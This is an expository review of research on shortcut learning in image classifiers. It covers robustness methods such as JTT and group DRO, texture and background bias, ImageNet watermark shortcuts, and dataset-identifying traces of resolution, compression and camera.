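JTT has several settings to choose, including how long to train the first network, how much extra weight to give its errors and when to stop training the second network. Average accuracy on data like the training set is a poor guide, because choosing by it would lead to standard training or to settings that behave like it. In Zhang and colleagues' Waterbirds comparison, standard training averaged 97.3% and every more robust method scored lower, with JTT at 89.3%.

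Researchers therefore choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires a group label for every validation image. *Just Train Twice*, for example, covers cases where group labels are unavailable for the training data and may exist only for a much smaller validation set.

Needing group labels to choose settings weakens the claim that these methods work without them. The methods are attractive mainly because they might correct a shortcut nobody has noticed, but nobody can label the groups for such a shortcut. If the labels record the background while the network relies on the type of camera, using them to choose settings may not help at all.

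The validation labels also carry a lot of information. Waterbirds has 133 waterbirds on land in its validation set, more than twice the 56 in its training set. Retraining the last layer on a balanced sample of the validation images reached 92.9%, higher than LfF, JTT and CNC, so anyone who has these labels may do better to use them for training. Even choosing settings by average accuracy on this validation set would favour robust ones, because its designers balanced the backgrounds within each class. For a stricter test, researchers would choose every setting using data as skewed as the training set, without group labels.

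### Very small groups

In their April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested corrections under much harsher conditions. They used five datasets:

- **Squares:** artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **CelebA Smiling:** faces with an added watermark whose opacity correlates with smiling.
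- **CelebA Blond:** hair colour, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue slides, some with cancer, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the shortcut.

All but Follicles came in two versions with different patterns of bias, giving nine tasks. Eight of the tasks had only 800 training images, with eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two in each minority group. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and then applied five corrections to it. The table shows accuracy averaged over the nine tasks. Methods that need group labels were given the true ones.

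| Correction | How it works | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Refits the last layer on balanced data | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Continues training on the worst-group loss | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the representation | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
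| CFKD | Adds generated conflicting examples | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes small, realistic changes to an image until the network's prediction flips. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the network has responded to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. CFKD had the highest mean over groups on six of the nine tasks.

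The comparison favours CFKD because it had help from a teacher network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and the other methods did not. Group DRO and DFR were also at a disadvantage because they started from a network that already fitted most of the training sets almost perfectly, and DFR had to reuse training images instead of the recommended held-out ones. The study did not include LfF, JTT or CNC. Its ranking therefore applies to repairing a biased network with very few images, and does not contradict the results on the larger benchmarks.

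Choosing settings was unreliable for every method that relied on the tiny validation groups. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and random guessing gets both right a quarter of the time. On one version of CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC was applied at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth.

### When a first model's errors mislead

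LfF, JTT and CNC need a first model that relies on the shortcut and little else. A network trained to completion on Waterbirds classifies every training image correctly, leaving no errors to upweight. Enough regularisation prevents this perfect fit. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, standard training with a strong weight penalty misclassified about 36 of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. Stopping early raised the number to about 52.

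The first model is also less useful when the core feature is easy to learn or the spurious one is complex. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the first model's output identified the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images but gender in only 84.0% of CelebA images. Deliberately strengthening the first model's bias does not always work either. On coloured digits where colour matched the class 99.5% of the time, LfF scored 0% on the worst group, the same as standard training, while JTT reached 74.5%.

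Mislabelled images can also receive extra weight. If a landbird on land is labelled "waterbird", a first model that relies on the background will predict "landbird", as it does for a real waterbird on land. Neither prediction matches the label, so both images are given more weight, and the second model learns from a false label. As correctly labelled images that conflict with the shortcut become rarer, fewer label errors are enough to outnumber them.

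Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of falsely flagged images on the coloured digits by replacing the first model's predictions with the true colours and then randomising a share of those colours. They did not alter the class labels.

| Share randomised | JTT, worst group | CNC, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 1% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 25% | 43.6% | 53.2% |

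Randomising just 1% lowered JTT's score by eight points. Only one image in 200 was a conflicting example, so the falsely flagged images probably outnumbered the real ones. CNC lost less, but it also degraded steadily.

A coreset is a small part of a training set that is meant to produce nearly as good a model as the whole. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing coresets on ten biased datasets. One way of scoring an image's difficulty was to measure the size of a trained model's error on it, which is close to the signal Just Train Twice (JTT) uses. Images that conflict with the shortcut tended to have high scores, and coresets of the hardest images were less biased than random ones.

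Less biased coresets did not reliably produce more robust models. For models trained on 40% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.6% with the hardest images and 58.2% with a random selection. On CelebA the order reversed, with 38.3% for the hardest images, 58.9% for a random selection and 79.0% for the easiest.

The researchers then held the number of images from each group fixed and varied only their difficulty. On Waterbirds and a set of car images, choosing the hardest images in each group gave robustness similar to or worse than choosing at random. Mislabelled and highly unusual images also receive high difficulty scores, although they are poor examples of their class. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved worst-group accuracy in several of the smallest coresets. Dharmasiri and colleagues present this as a caveat for methods that identify conflicting examples by their difficulty. It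 applies less directly to JTT, which also keeps the easy images and so should be less affected.

Reweighting cannot work if the training set contains no conflicting examples. Two of the four groups in group DRO would be empty. The errors that JTT collects would be blurred, unusual or mislabelled birds, and CNC would build its pairs from the same misleading errors. The remaining options are to collect or create conflicting examples.

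### Repainting the background

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, make new images with an image generator. Their July 2026 method has four steps:

1. An object detector finds the bird, and a second model traces its outline.
2. The generator repaints everything outside the outline four times, as an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest. The original bird goes back on top, and the detector filters out any picture in which it can no longer find the bird.
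3. The encoder trains contrastively to match two repainted versions of the same photograph.
4. The whole network trains on the class labels, first with equal group weights and then with group DRO.

Unlike two ordinary crops, two repainted versions share only the bird, so the encoder cannot match them by the background.

The method scored 92.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds and last-layer retraining scored 92.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The two also performed about equally well on NICO++. The method's clearest gain was on MetaShift, where the training photographs show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the test photographs show both with shelves. It scored 81.7% there, compared with 78.3% for the best earlier method and 67.1% for group DRO.

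The contrastive step appears to matter more than the extra images. Without that step, the score on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for group DRO on the original photographs. They also describe the groups inconsistently. They say that each repainted image takes the group of its new background, which should produce more than 2,000 waterbirds on land. But they list only 280, exactly five times the original 56, which would result if every image had kept its old group.

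The method still needs group labels, both for training and for choosing settings. Someone must also know that the background is the shortcut, and the shortcut must be separable from the object. Changing the background of a face photo, for example, would not remove the link between gender and hair colour.

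## ImageNet classifiers and their use of texture, background and watermarks

Unlike Waterbirds, which has a deliberately chosen shortcut labelled in every image, ImageNet has no shortcut labels. Its photographs come from the web and cover 1,000 classes, and nobody knows in advance which of their regularities a classifier will use. Researchers therefore alter one cue in the test images and measure how the predictions change.

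### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of a second, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. The test has 1,280 of these images from 16 everyday categories. Its score, the shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

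$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers and ResNet-50 in only 22.1%. Three other convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Texture predicts ImageNet labels well. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images, against 92.9% for the ordinary version. Repainting the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings makes texture uninformative. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn shape.

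Texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than background because it is part of the object, as skin is part of an elephant. A classifier that relies on texture makes mistakes when the surface changes but the object does not, as in a line drawing.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the transferred textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture cue. The human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

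Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They smoothed away texture with an edge-preserving filter, removed colour, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept. The vision transformer is a newer kind of network that splits an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them.

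| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffling than from the smoothing, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Training the same architecture with a modern recipe removed much of this weakness. Networks trained on satellite photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

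However, the shuffling may have damaged the images more than the smoothing did. In Burgert and colleagues' checks, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the measured texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the measured shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) corrects for this by comparing transformations at settings that make the categories about equally hard to separate. It uses blurring to suppress texture and a grid distortion to suppress shape. At these settings, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blurring, which supports the original claim.

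The original test has other faults. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks predict any ImageNet class rather than one from a short list, the predictions matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about which textures the images contained. Convolutional networks probably rely heavily on texture, but the 22.1% figure is a poor measure of how heavily.

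### Swapped backgrounds

Background is easier to isolate than texture, because researchers can cut out an object and paste it elsewhere. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this for nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same class, and then onto one from a random class. Both sets of composites contain the same pasting artefacts, so the gap in a classifier's accuracy between them measures how much it relies on the background.

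The gap was 6 to 14 points for classifiers trained on the whole of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes alone. More accurate classifiers tended to have smaller gaps. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, still classified roughly 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, a search through many backgrounds found at least one that changed the prediction to the background's class, though the search makes this a worst-case figure.

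Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch between object and background. They ranked backgrounds by the distance between the background's original class and the object's class, measured as an average over ten trained classifiers. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. The models included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. When the object was removed and the gap filled in, six representative models still predicted the object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

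The decline is an average. A minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than nature scenes, had the opposite effect. The decline also depends on measuring distance the way image classifiers do; distances based on word meanings gave different curves.

Bersch and colleagues examined one vision transformer to see whether these errors came from missing information. For some misclassified images, many patches pointed to the right object but the final prediction did not. Using those patches to re-rank the model's guesses raised accuracy by 5.7 points, measured on the same images they had used to develop the method. But most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds occurred in images where few patches pointed to the object, and last-layer retraining would probably not correct those errors.

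### The watermark on the cartons

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, reported that ImageNet classifiers also use watermarks, a less obvious shortcut than texture and background, which researchers had suspected for years. Many training photographs of the class "carton" (a cardboard box) have a Chinese watermark across the centre naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the validation photographs of cartons has such a watermark, and ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

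To test for this shortcut, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a transparent watermark on every image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. It lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average across the models they tested, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

The link with cartons may explain only part of that fall. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so the watermark probably disturbs recognition in other ways too, for instance by covering part of the object. Accuracy on cartons is more specific evidence of the link, because a watermark should not make a box easier to recognise. Adding the watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy on this class by 40 points, and CLIP, without training on ImageNet, gained 12 to 16 points. Li and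 colleagues found similar watermarked cartons in LAION, a web dataset used to train some versions of CLIP.

The study also tested encoders trained without labels. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, and the masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. ViT-B/16 is a common vision transformer.

| Architecture | Training | Accuracy lost with watermark | Accuracy gained on cartons |
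|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 26.7 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3, linear head | 20.7 | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 6.7 | 26 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3, linear head | 16.0 | 22 |
| ViT-B/16 | MAE, then fine-tuned on labels | 4.6 | 24 |

The MoCo v3 encoders evidently represent the watermark, and the linear head learns from the labelled images to associate it with cartons. Their vulnerability relative to supervised encoders depends on the architecture. MoCo v3 lost less accuracy than supervised training when both used ResNet-50, but it lost more with ViT-B/16, where its background gap was also larger (7.8 points against 5.4). The MAE result provides little evidence about learning without labels, because fine-tuning changed the whole network.

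### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

A network that can use several shortcuts may replace one with another. Li and colleagues tested this with UrbanCars, a set of composite images to be classified as urban cars, such as sedans, or country cars, such as trucks. Each image has two spurious features, the background and an extra object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each feature matches the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other, so both conflict with the label in only 0.25%.

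The table shows how many points each method's accuracy falls below its average when one or both cues conflict. JTT gives extra weight to the examples its first network misclassified, and the number of passes is how long that network trained.

| Method | Group labels used in training | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
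| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| JTT, one pass | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

With labels for the background alone, group DRO cut the loss from a conflicting background to about a quarter of its former size but more than doubled the loss from a conflicting extra object. This would be expected from the data, because giving more weight to conflicting backgrounds makes the background less useful, while the extra object still agrees with the label 95% of the time and becomes the best easy cue left.

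JTT has the same problem without any labels, because a network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, the standard network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the extra object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The first network's errors are therefore mostly images with conflicting backgrounds if it trains for one pass, and include more images with conflicting objects if it trains for two.

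Li and colleagues report that on ImageNet, too, making a classifier rely less on one shortcut can make it rely more on others, but the evidence there is weaker. When they refitted the last layer of ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, the accuracy lost to changed texture fell from 69.4 to 64.0 points, while the accuracy gained on cartons by adding a watermark rose from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that rise amounts to three images. The accuracy lost to random backgrounds grew by only half a point.

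Their remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, along with a classifier that estimates which alteration is present and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, it reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues conflict with the label from 69.2 to 5.9 points. The method needs no group labels, but someone must know the shortcuts and be able to alter each one.

### Removing one patch at a time

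Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (April 2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure which parts of a photograph a model relies on without choosing a suspect cue in advance. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. The researchers remove one token, run the model again, and record how far the probability of the correct class falls:

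$$\Delta_k = p - p_{-k}$$

Here $p$ is the probability with all the tokens and $p_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$. They then compare the tokens outside a human-drawn box around the object with those inside it. One measure, the average token spuriosity index (A-TSI), uses the mean effect in each region, and the other (M-TSI) uses the largest:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{out}} \Delta_k}{\operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{in}} \Delta_k}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{out}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \in \text{in}} \Delta_k}$$

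If removing the most influential token inside the object's bounding box lowers the probability by 10 points, and removing the most influential token outside it lowers the probability by 6, M-TSI is 0.6. A value above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box.

Removing a token is a cleaner way to hide part of an image than painting over a patch, because the paint can become a cue. ResNet-50 needs a complete image, so patches have to be painted over, and it classified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball.

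Kang and colleagues compared three versions of ViT-B/16, one supervised and two self-supervised (MAE and DINO). DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a different view of the same image. The table gives average scores for 26,317 ImageNet images that all three models classified correctly and 12,458 that at least one misclassified. It excludes images in which the object's bounding box almost filled the frame.

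| Training | M-TSI, all correct | A-TSI, all correct | M-TSI, some wrong | A-TSI, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

On the correctly classified images, DINO relied much less on patches outside the box than the supervised model with the same architecture did, while MAE relied on them slightly more. DINO and MAE both pretrain without labels, so the lack of labels cannot by itself explain DINO's low score. The comparison has only one model for each method, so it cannot show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

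A patch outside the box also doesn't always contain a spurious feature. Ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars had the highest M-TSI in all three models, partly because such objects can be smaller than a single patch. The box around a space bar also leaves out the rest of the keyboard. Removing a single token may understate reliance on a large background, since a lake, for example, still fills dozens of other patches. The method is well suited to detecting small cues such as watermarks, and Kang and colleagues did find images in which the most influential tokens lay on one.

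### Recent self-supervised encoders

Newer self-supervised encoders do much better on images that differ from the ImageNet training set. *DINOv3* reports scores on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, and ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The scores come from linear probes trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Encoder | Labels in encoder training? | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
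|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Yes | 74.3% | 94.3% |
| DINOv2 | No | 66.4% | 81.1% |
| Web-DINO | No | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| DINOv3 | No | 79.0% | 91.1% |

DINOv3 scored 12.6 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ObjectNet and 10 points higher on ImageNet-R. It also beat ViT-22B, a very large supervised model, on ObjectNet, though the ViT-22B results come from a slightly different procedure. These scores measure overall accuracy under changed conditions, so they don't show which shortcuts an encoder has stopped using.

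They are also poor evidence that training without labels makes an encoder robust. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as DINOv2. Its main training set contains 1.7 billion images, which its developers selected from about 17 billion Instagram images to cover visual concepts evenly. ImageNet's training photographs, without their labels, made up 10% of the training batches. In a shorter experiment with the same training method, replacing the raw images with the selected mixture raised ObjectNet accuracy from 70.3% to 72.8%.

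Model size alone does not guarantee high scores either. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3 and also trains without labels, but it scored 9.3 points lower on ObjectNet and 15.5 lower on ImageNet-R. To isolate the effect of labels, researchers would need a supervised encoder of the same size trained on the same images, but most of those images have no labels.

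## Traces of resolution, compression and camera in datasets and encoders

Besides visible marks such as watermarks, photographs carry traces of the camera, file compression and resizing that people rarely notice. These traces can differ between datasets, and between classes within one dataset, so a network may use them as shortcuts. Researchers began to suspect this partly because of a game in which a classifier guesses which dataset an image came from.

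### Guessing the dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a classifier could tell which dataset an image came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 training images from each of 12 datasets and trained a linear classifier on simple descriptions of them, such as tiny thumbnails. The best classifier identified the source of 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing. Differences in subject were only part of the reason. Using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, they got 61% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

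Such differences limit how well a model works on other datasets. Car classifiers had an average precision of 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Torralba and Efros suggested several causes, including how collectors select images and the habits of photographers. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) adds the camera as another.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using three much larger collections: YFCC (Flickr photographs), and CC and DataComp (images from the wider web). They trained a ConvNeXt on a million images from each, and it identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples without a time limit. A network with only 7,000 parameters,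 compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50, reached 72.4%.

The networks had not simply memorised their training images, since accuracy on new images stayed at chance when Liu and He split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. They also argued that the networks used more than low-level traces, because networks trained and tested on images with added noise, blur, altered colours or very low resolution still reached between 68% and 81% accuracy. A linear probe on the frozen dataset classifier reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, against 6.7% for a network with random weights, so the classifier had learned something about image content.

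Encoders trained without labels also represent these differences. A linear head on an MAE encoder trained only on ImageNet identified the correct dataset for 76.2% of images. Accuracy was 78.4% when the encoder had trained on the three collections without dataset labels, and 82.9% when the same architecture was trained entirely to identify the dataset. Contrastive encoders also fit the dataset they train on. MoCo v3's loss on DataComp images was 1.77 after training on DataComp but 2.67 after training on YFCC.

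### How resolution survives resizing

Liu and He resized and cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and concluded that the network could not directly use the original resolution. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, April 2026) disputes this. Enlarging a 100-pixel thumbnail makes it blurry, while shrinking a 2,000-pixel photograph merges many pixels into one. Since the three collections differ in their typical image sizes, these effects can reveal which collection an image came from.

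Their most direct test gave procedurally generated textures to three networks trained on the real collections, with 1,000 textures at each of two sizes. At 100 pixels, where DataComp images predominate, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 pixels, where CC images are the most common, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC. The textures contain no objects or scenes that could explain the switch, so the networks must respond to resolution. But because a texture gives a network little else to use, the test does not measure how much the networks rely on resolution when they classify real photographs.

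Shrinking every image to 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224 reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. The resizing partly hides the original resolution but also removes real detail, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The remaining accuracy is still twice that of guessing.

In the other test, Saleknia and Sabokrou resized each image to 224 pixels and back, subtracted the original, and trained networks on the difference. Accuracy rose to 88–89%. The difference images include outlines and textures of objects, because these are part of the fine detail lost in resizing, although Saleknia and Sabokrou regard the images as containing only resizing artefacts. The procedure probably also makes the original size easier to detect, because an image smaller than 224 pixels loses very little when enlarged and shrunk again, so its difference image should be almost blank.

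### What clustering can miss

Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that the collections differ little in content. They computed DINOv2 representations of the images, compressed each to 20 numbers, and used K-means to form three clusters without using the dataset names. Even with the best matching of clusters to datasets, only 46.95% of the images fell in the right cluster. A linear head trained on frozen DINOv2 features reached 66.91% accuracy, and fine-tuning the last part of the network raised this to 85.67%. They conclude that supervised dataset guessing greatly overstates differences in content.

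The conclusion does not follow, because of the way K-means works. It chooses cluster centres $\mu$ and assigns each representation $z_i$ to a cluster $c_i$ so as to minimise the total squared distance:

$$\min \sum_i \lVert z_i - \mu_{c_i} \rVert^2$$

Suppose the images form two equal-sized groups whose centres are a distance $d$ apart. Giving each group its own cluster centre, instead of a shared one, lowers the average squared distance from an image to its cluster centre by $d^2/4$. K-means therefore tends to split images along their largest differences, whether or not those differences separate the datasets.

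For example, one dataset might contain only cats and cars, and another only dogs and trucks, in equal numbers. If animals and vehicles are 10 units apart, separating them reduces the average squared distance between an image and its cluster centre by 25. If cats and dogs are 3 units apart, and cars and trucks are too, separating the datasets reduces it by at most 2.25. With two clusters, K-means would therefore put the animals in one and the vehicles in the other. Each cluster would contain equal numbers of images from both datasets, so the score would be 50%, the same as guessing, even though the datasets have no category in common.

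Saleknia and Sabokrou got a similar result when they enlarged DataComp images with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail, and tested whether each method could tell the enlarged images from the originals. K-means scored 50.01%, which is chance, but a linear head on frozen DINOv2 features scored 76.61%. They count this in favour of clustering because the difference had nothing to do with content. But it also means that K-means can miss a difference that the representation contains, so it could miss a difference in content too.

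Their other checks do not remove this problem. They tried two to ten clusters and found weak agreement with the datasets throughout, but ten clusters are few for web images with thousands of subjects. The method did recover the classes of standard benchmarks, including those of 81.8% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but the images there probably differ most in object class.

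### Differences of content

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They replaced the images with descriptions that keep only part of each image's information, then trained a new classifier on each kind of description to identify which of the same three collections an image came from.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
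|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Images rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Type of object or surface at each pixel | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long captions | 66.1% |
| One-sentence captions | 63.8% |
| Boxes labelled with object names | 61.9% |
| List of objects present | about 52% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The captions are the most useful evidence here because they contain no pixels. A model generated them from the images, so a blurred image may have received a vaguer caption, but this is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 66% when chance is 33%. The outlines are weaker evidence because an image's sharpness can affect them.

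The collections do differ in subject matter. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, as one would expect of photographs uploaded to Flickr. DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds and more digital graphics, and CC falls in between. Zeng and colleagues link DataComp's content to its filters, which favoured images that resembled ImageNet's and images that matched their captions well. Saleknia and Sabokrou found similar themes among the images their clusters had matched correctly, and accept that some difference in content remains.

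Networks can therefore identify a dataset from both content and resolution. These experiments cannot show how much of the 84.7% accuracy comes from each, because the cues overlap. A small picture, for example, is also more likely to be a product image. The low human score is weak evidence that the datasets have similar content, since a text classifier given only captions did much better than people did. The success of the 7,000-parameter network fits the low-level explanation better, though even average colour gives some information about the source.

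### Measuring traces in encoders

Traces that identify a dataset do not necessarily act as shortcuts for recognising objects. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether such traces affect object recognition, using 47 frozen encoders. They studied traces of image processing, such as JPEG compression (which saves space by discarding fine detail), and traces of image capture, such as the camera model and exposure time.

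A linear head on some caption-trained encoders, such as CLIP, identified an image's JPEG setting from six options with over 80% accuracy. Processing was generally hardest to predict from self-supervised encoders. Camera data are harder to test because they correlate with the photograph's subject. The researchers therefore blacked out the central 95% of each photograph, so that a head could not, for example, guess the lens from a distant bird. Linear heads still identified the camera's manufacturer more often than chance (11%), with accuracy above 30% for some caption-trained encoders.

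In August 2026, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues used these tests in *Invisible Shortcuts* to study where the sensitivity comes from. Their first measure, metadata prediction, is the accuracy of a linear head trained to recover a processing or camera setting from the frozen representation. The second, semantic prediction, is how well the representation classifies ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar representations. The third, semantic prediction distraction, is how much the settings interfere with this classification.

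To measure distraction for a photograph of a cat, the researchers compress it with one JPEG setting and classify it twice. The first time, the training images of cats have the same setting as the test photograph and all other images have a different one. The second time, the other images share its setting and the cats do not. If $A_{\text{pos}}$ and $A_{\text{neg}}$ are the accuracies over all test images in the two cases, the distraction is

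$$\Delta = \lvert A_{\text{pos}} - A_{\text{neg}} \rvert$$

An encoder that ignores compression has a distraction of zero, because the photographs show the same things both times.

The camera that took a photograph can't be changed afterwards, so Ramos and colleagues used 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. The encoder had to find the photograph that matched a query, while the wrong choices came either from the same type of camera as the query or from the other type. The distraction is the difference between the encoder's success rates in the two cases. They reported that an encoder with a nearly perfect score could fall below 85% when the wrong choices came from the query's type of camera.

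### Correlations between settings and classes

Stojnić and colleagues propose that encoders become sensitive to these settings because the settings correlate with the training labels. They measured the association between JPEG settings and ImageNet classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $k$ is the number of classes or of settings, whichever is smaller, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts differ from those expected if class and setting were unrelated. V was 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. Across four architectures, encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to the settings.

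Both values of V are small, and part of each may be noise, because chance alone would produce a V of roughly 0.03 for the smaller version and 0.04 for the larger, assuming there are more classes than settings. The larger version would still have the stronger association after correcting for this. But it also has more images and classes, and the training procedures differed slightly, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the correlation.

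The researchers therefore created correlations of known strength between JPEG settings and classes. They defined 22 settings and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 classes. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to $p$. About 45 classes share each setting, so the setting narrows down an image's class but doesn't determine it.

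As $p$ rose, ResNet-50 encoders trained on these images encoded more information about JPEG settings, and distraction increased. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell when the correlation was strong, while accuracy on test images with the same link between class and setting rose, as expected of a shortcut. At $p = 0$, a linear head could barely identify the JPEG setting. It did better with an encoder trained on unaltered ImageNet, so the natural correlations, though weak, do seem to have an effect.

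The encoders also captured more information about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although only compression had been tied to class. They had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general. Tests at different depths of the network support this. In an ordinary ResNet-50, information about the settings increases over the first three of the five blocks and then declines. When compression is strongly correlated with class, the information keeps increasing, so the later layers no longer discard it.

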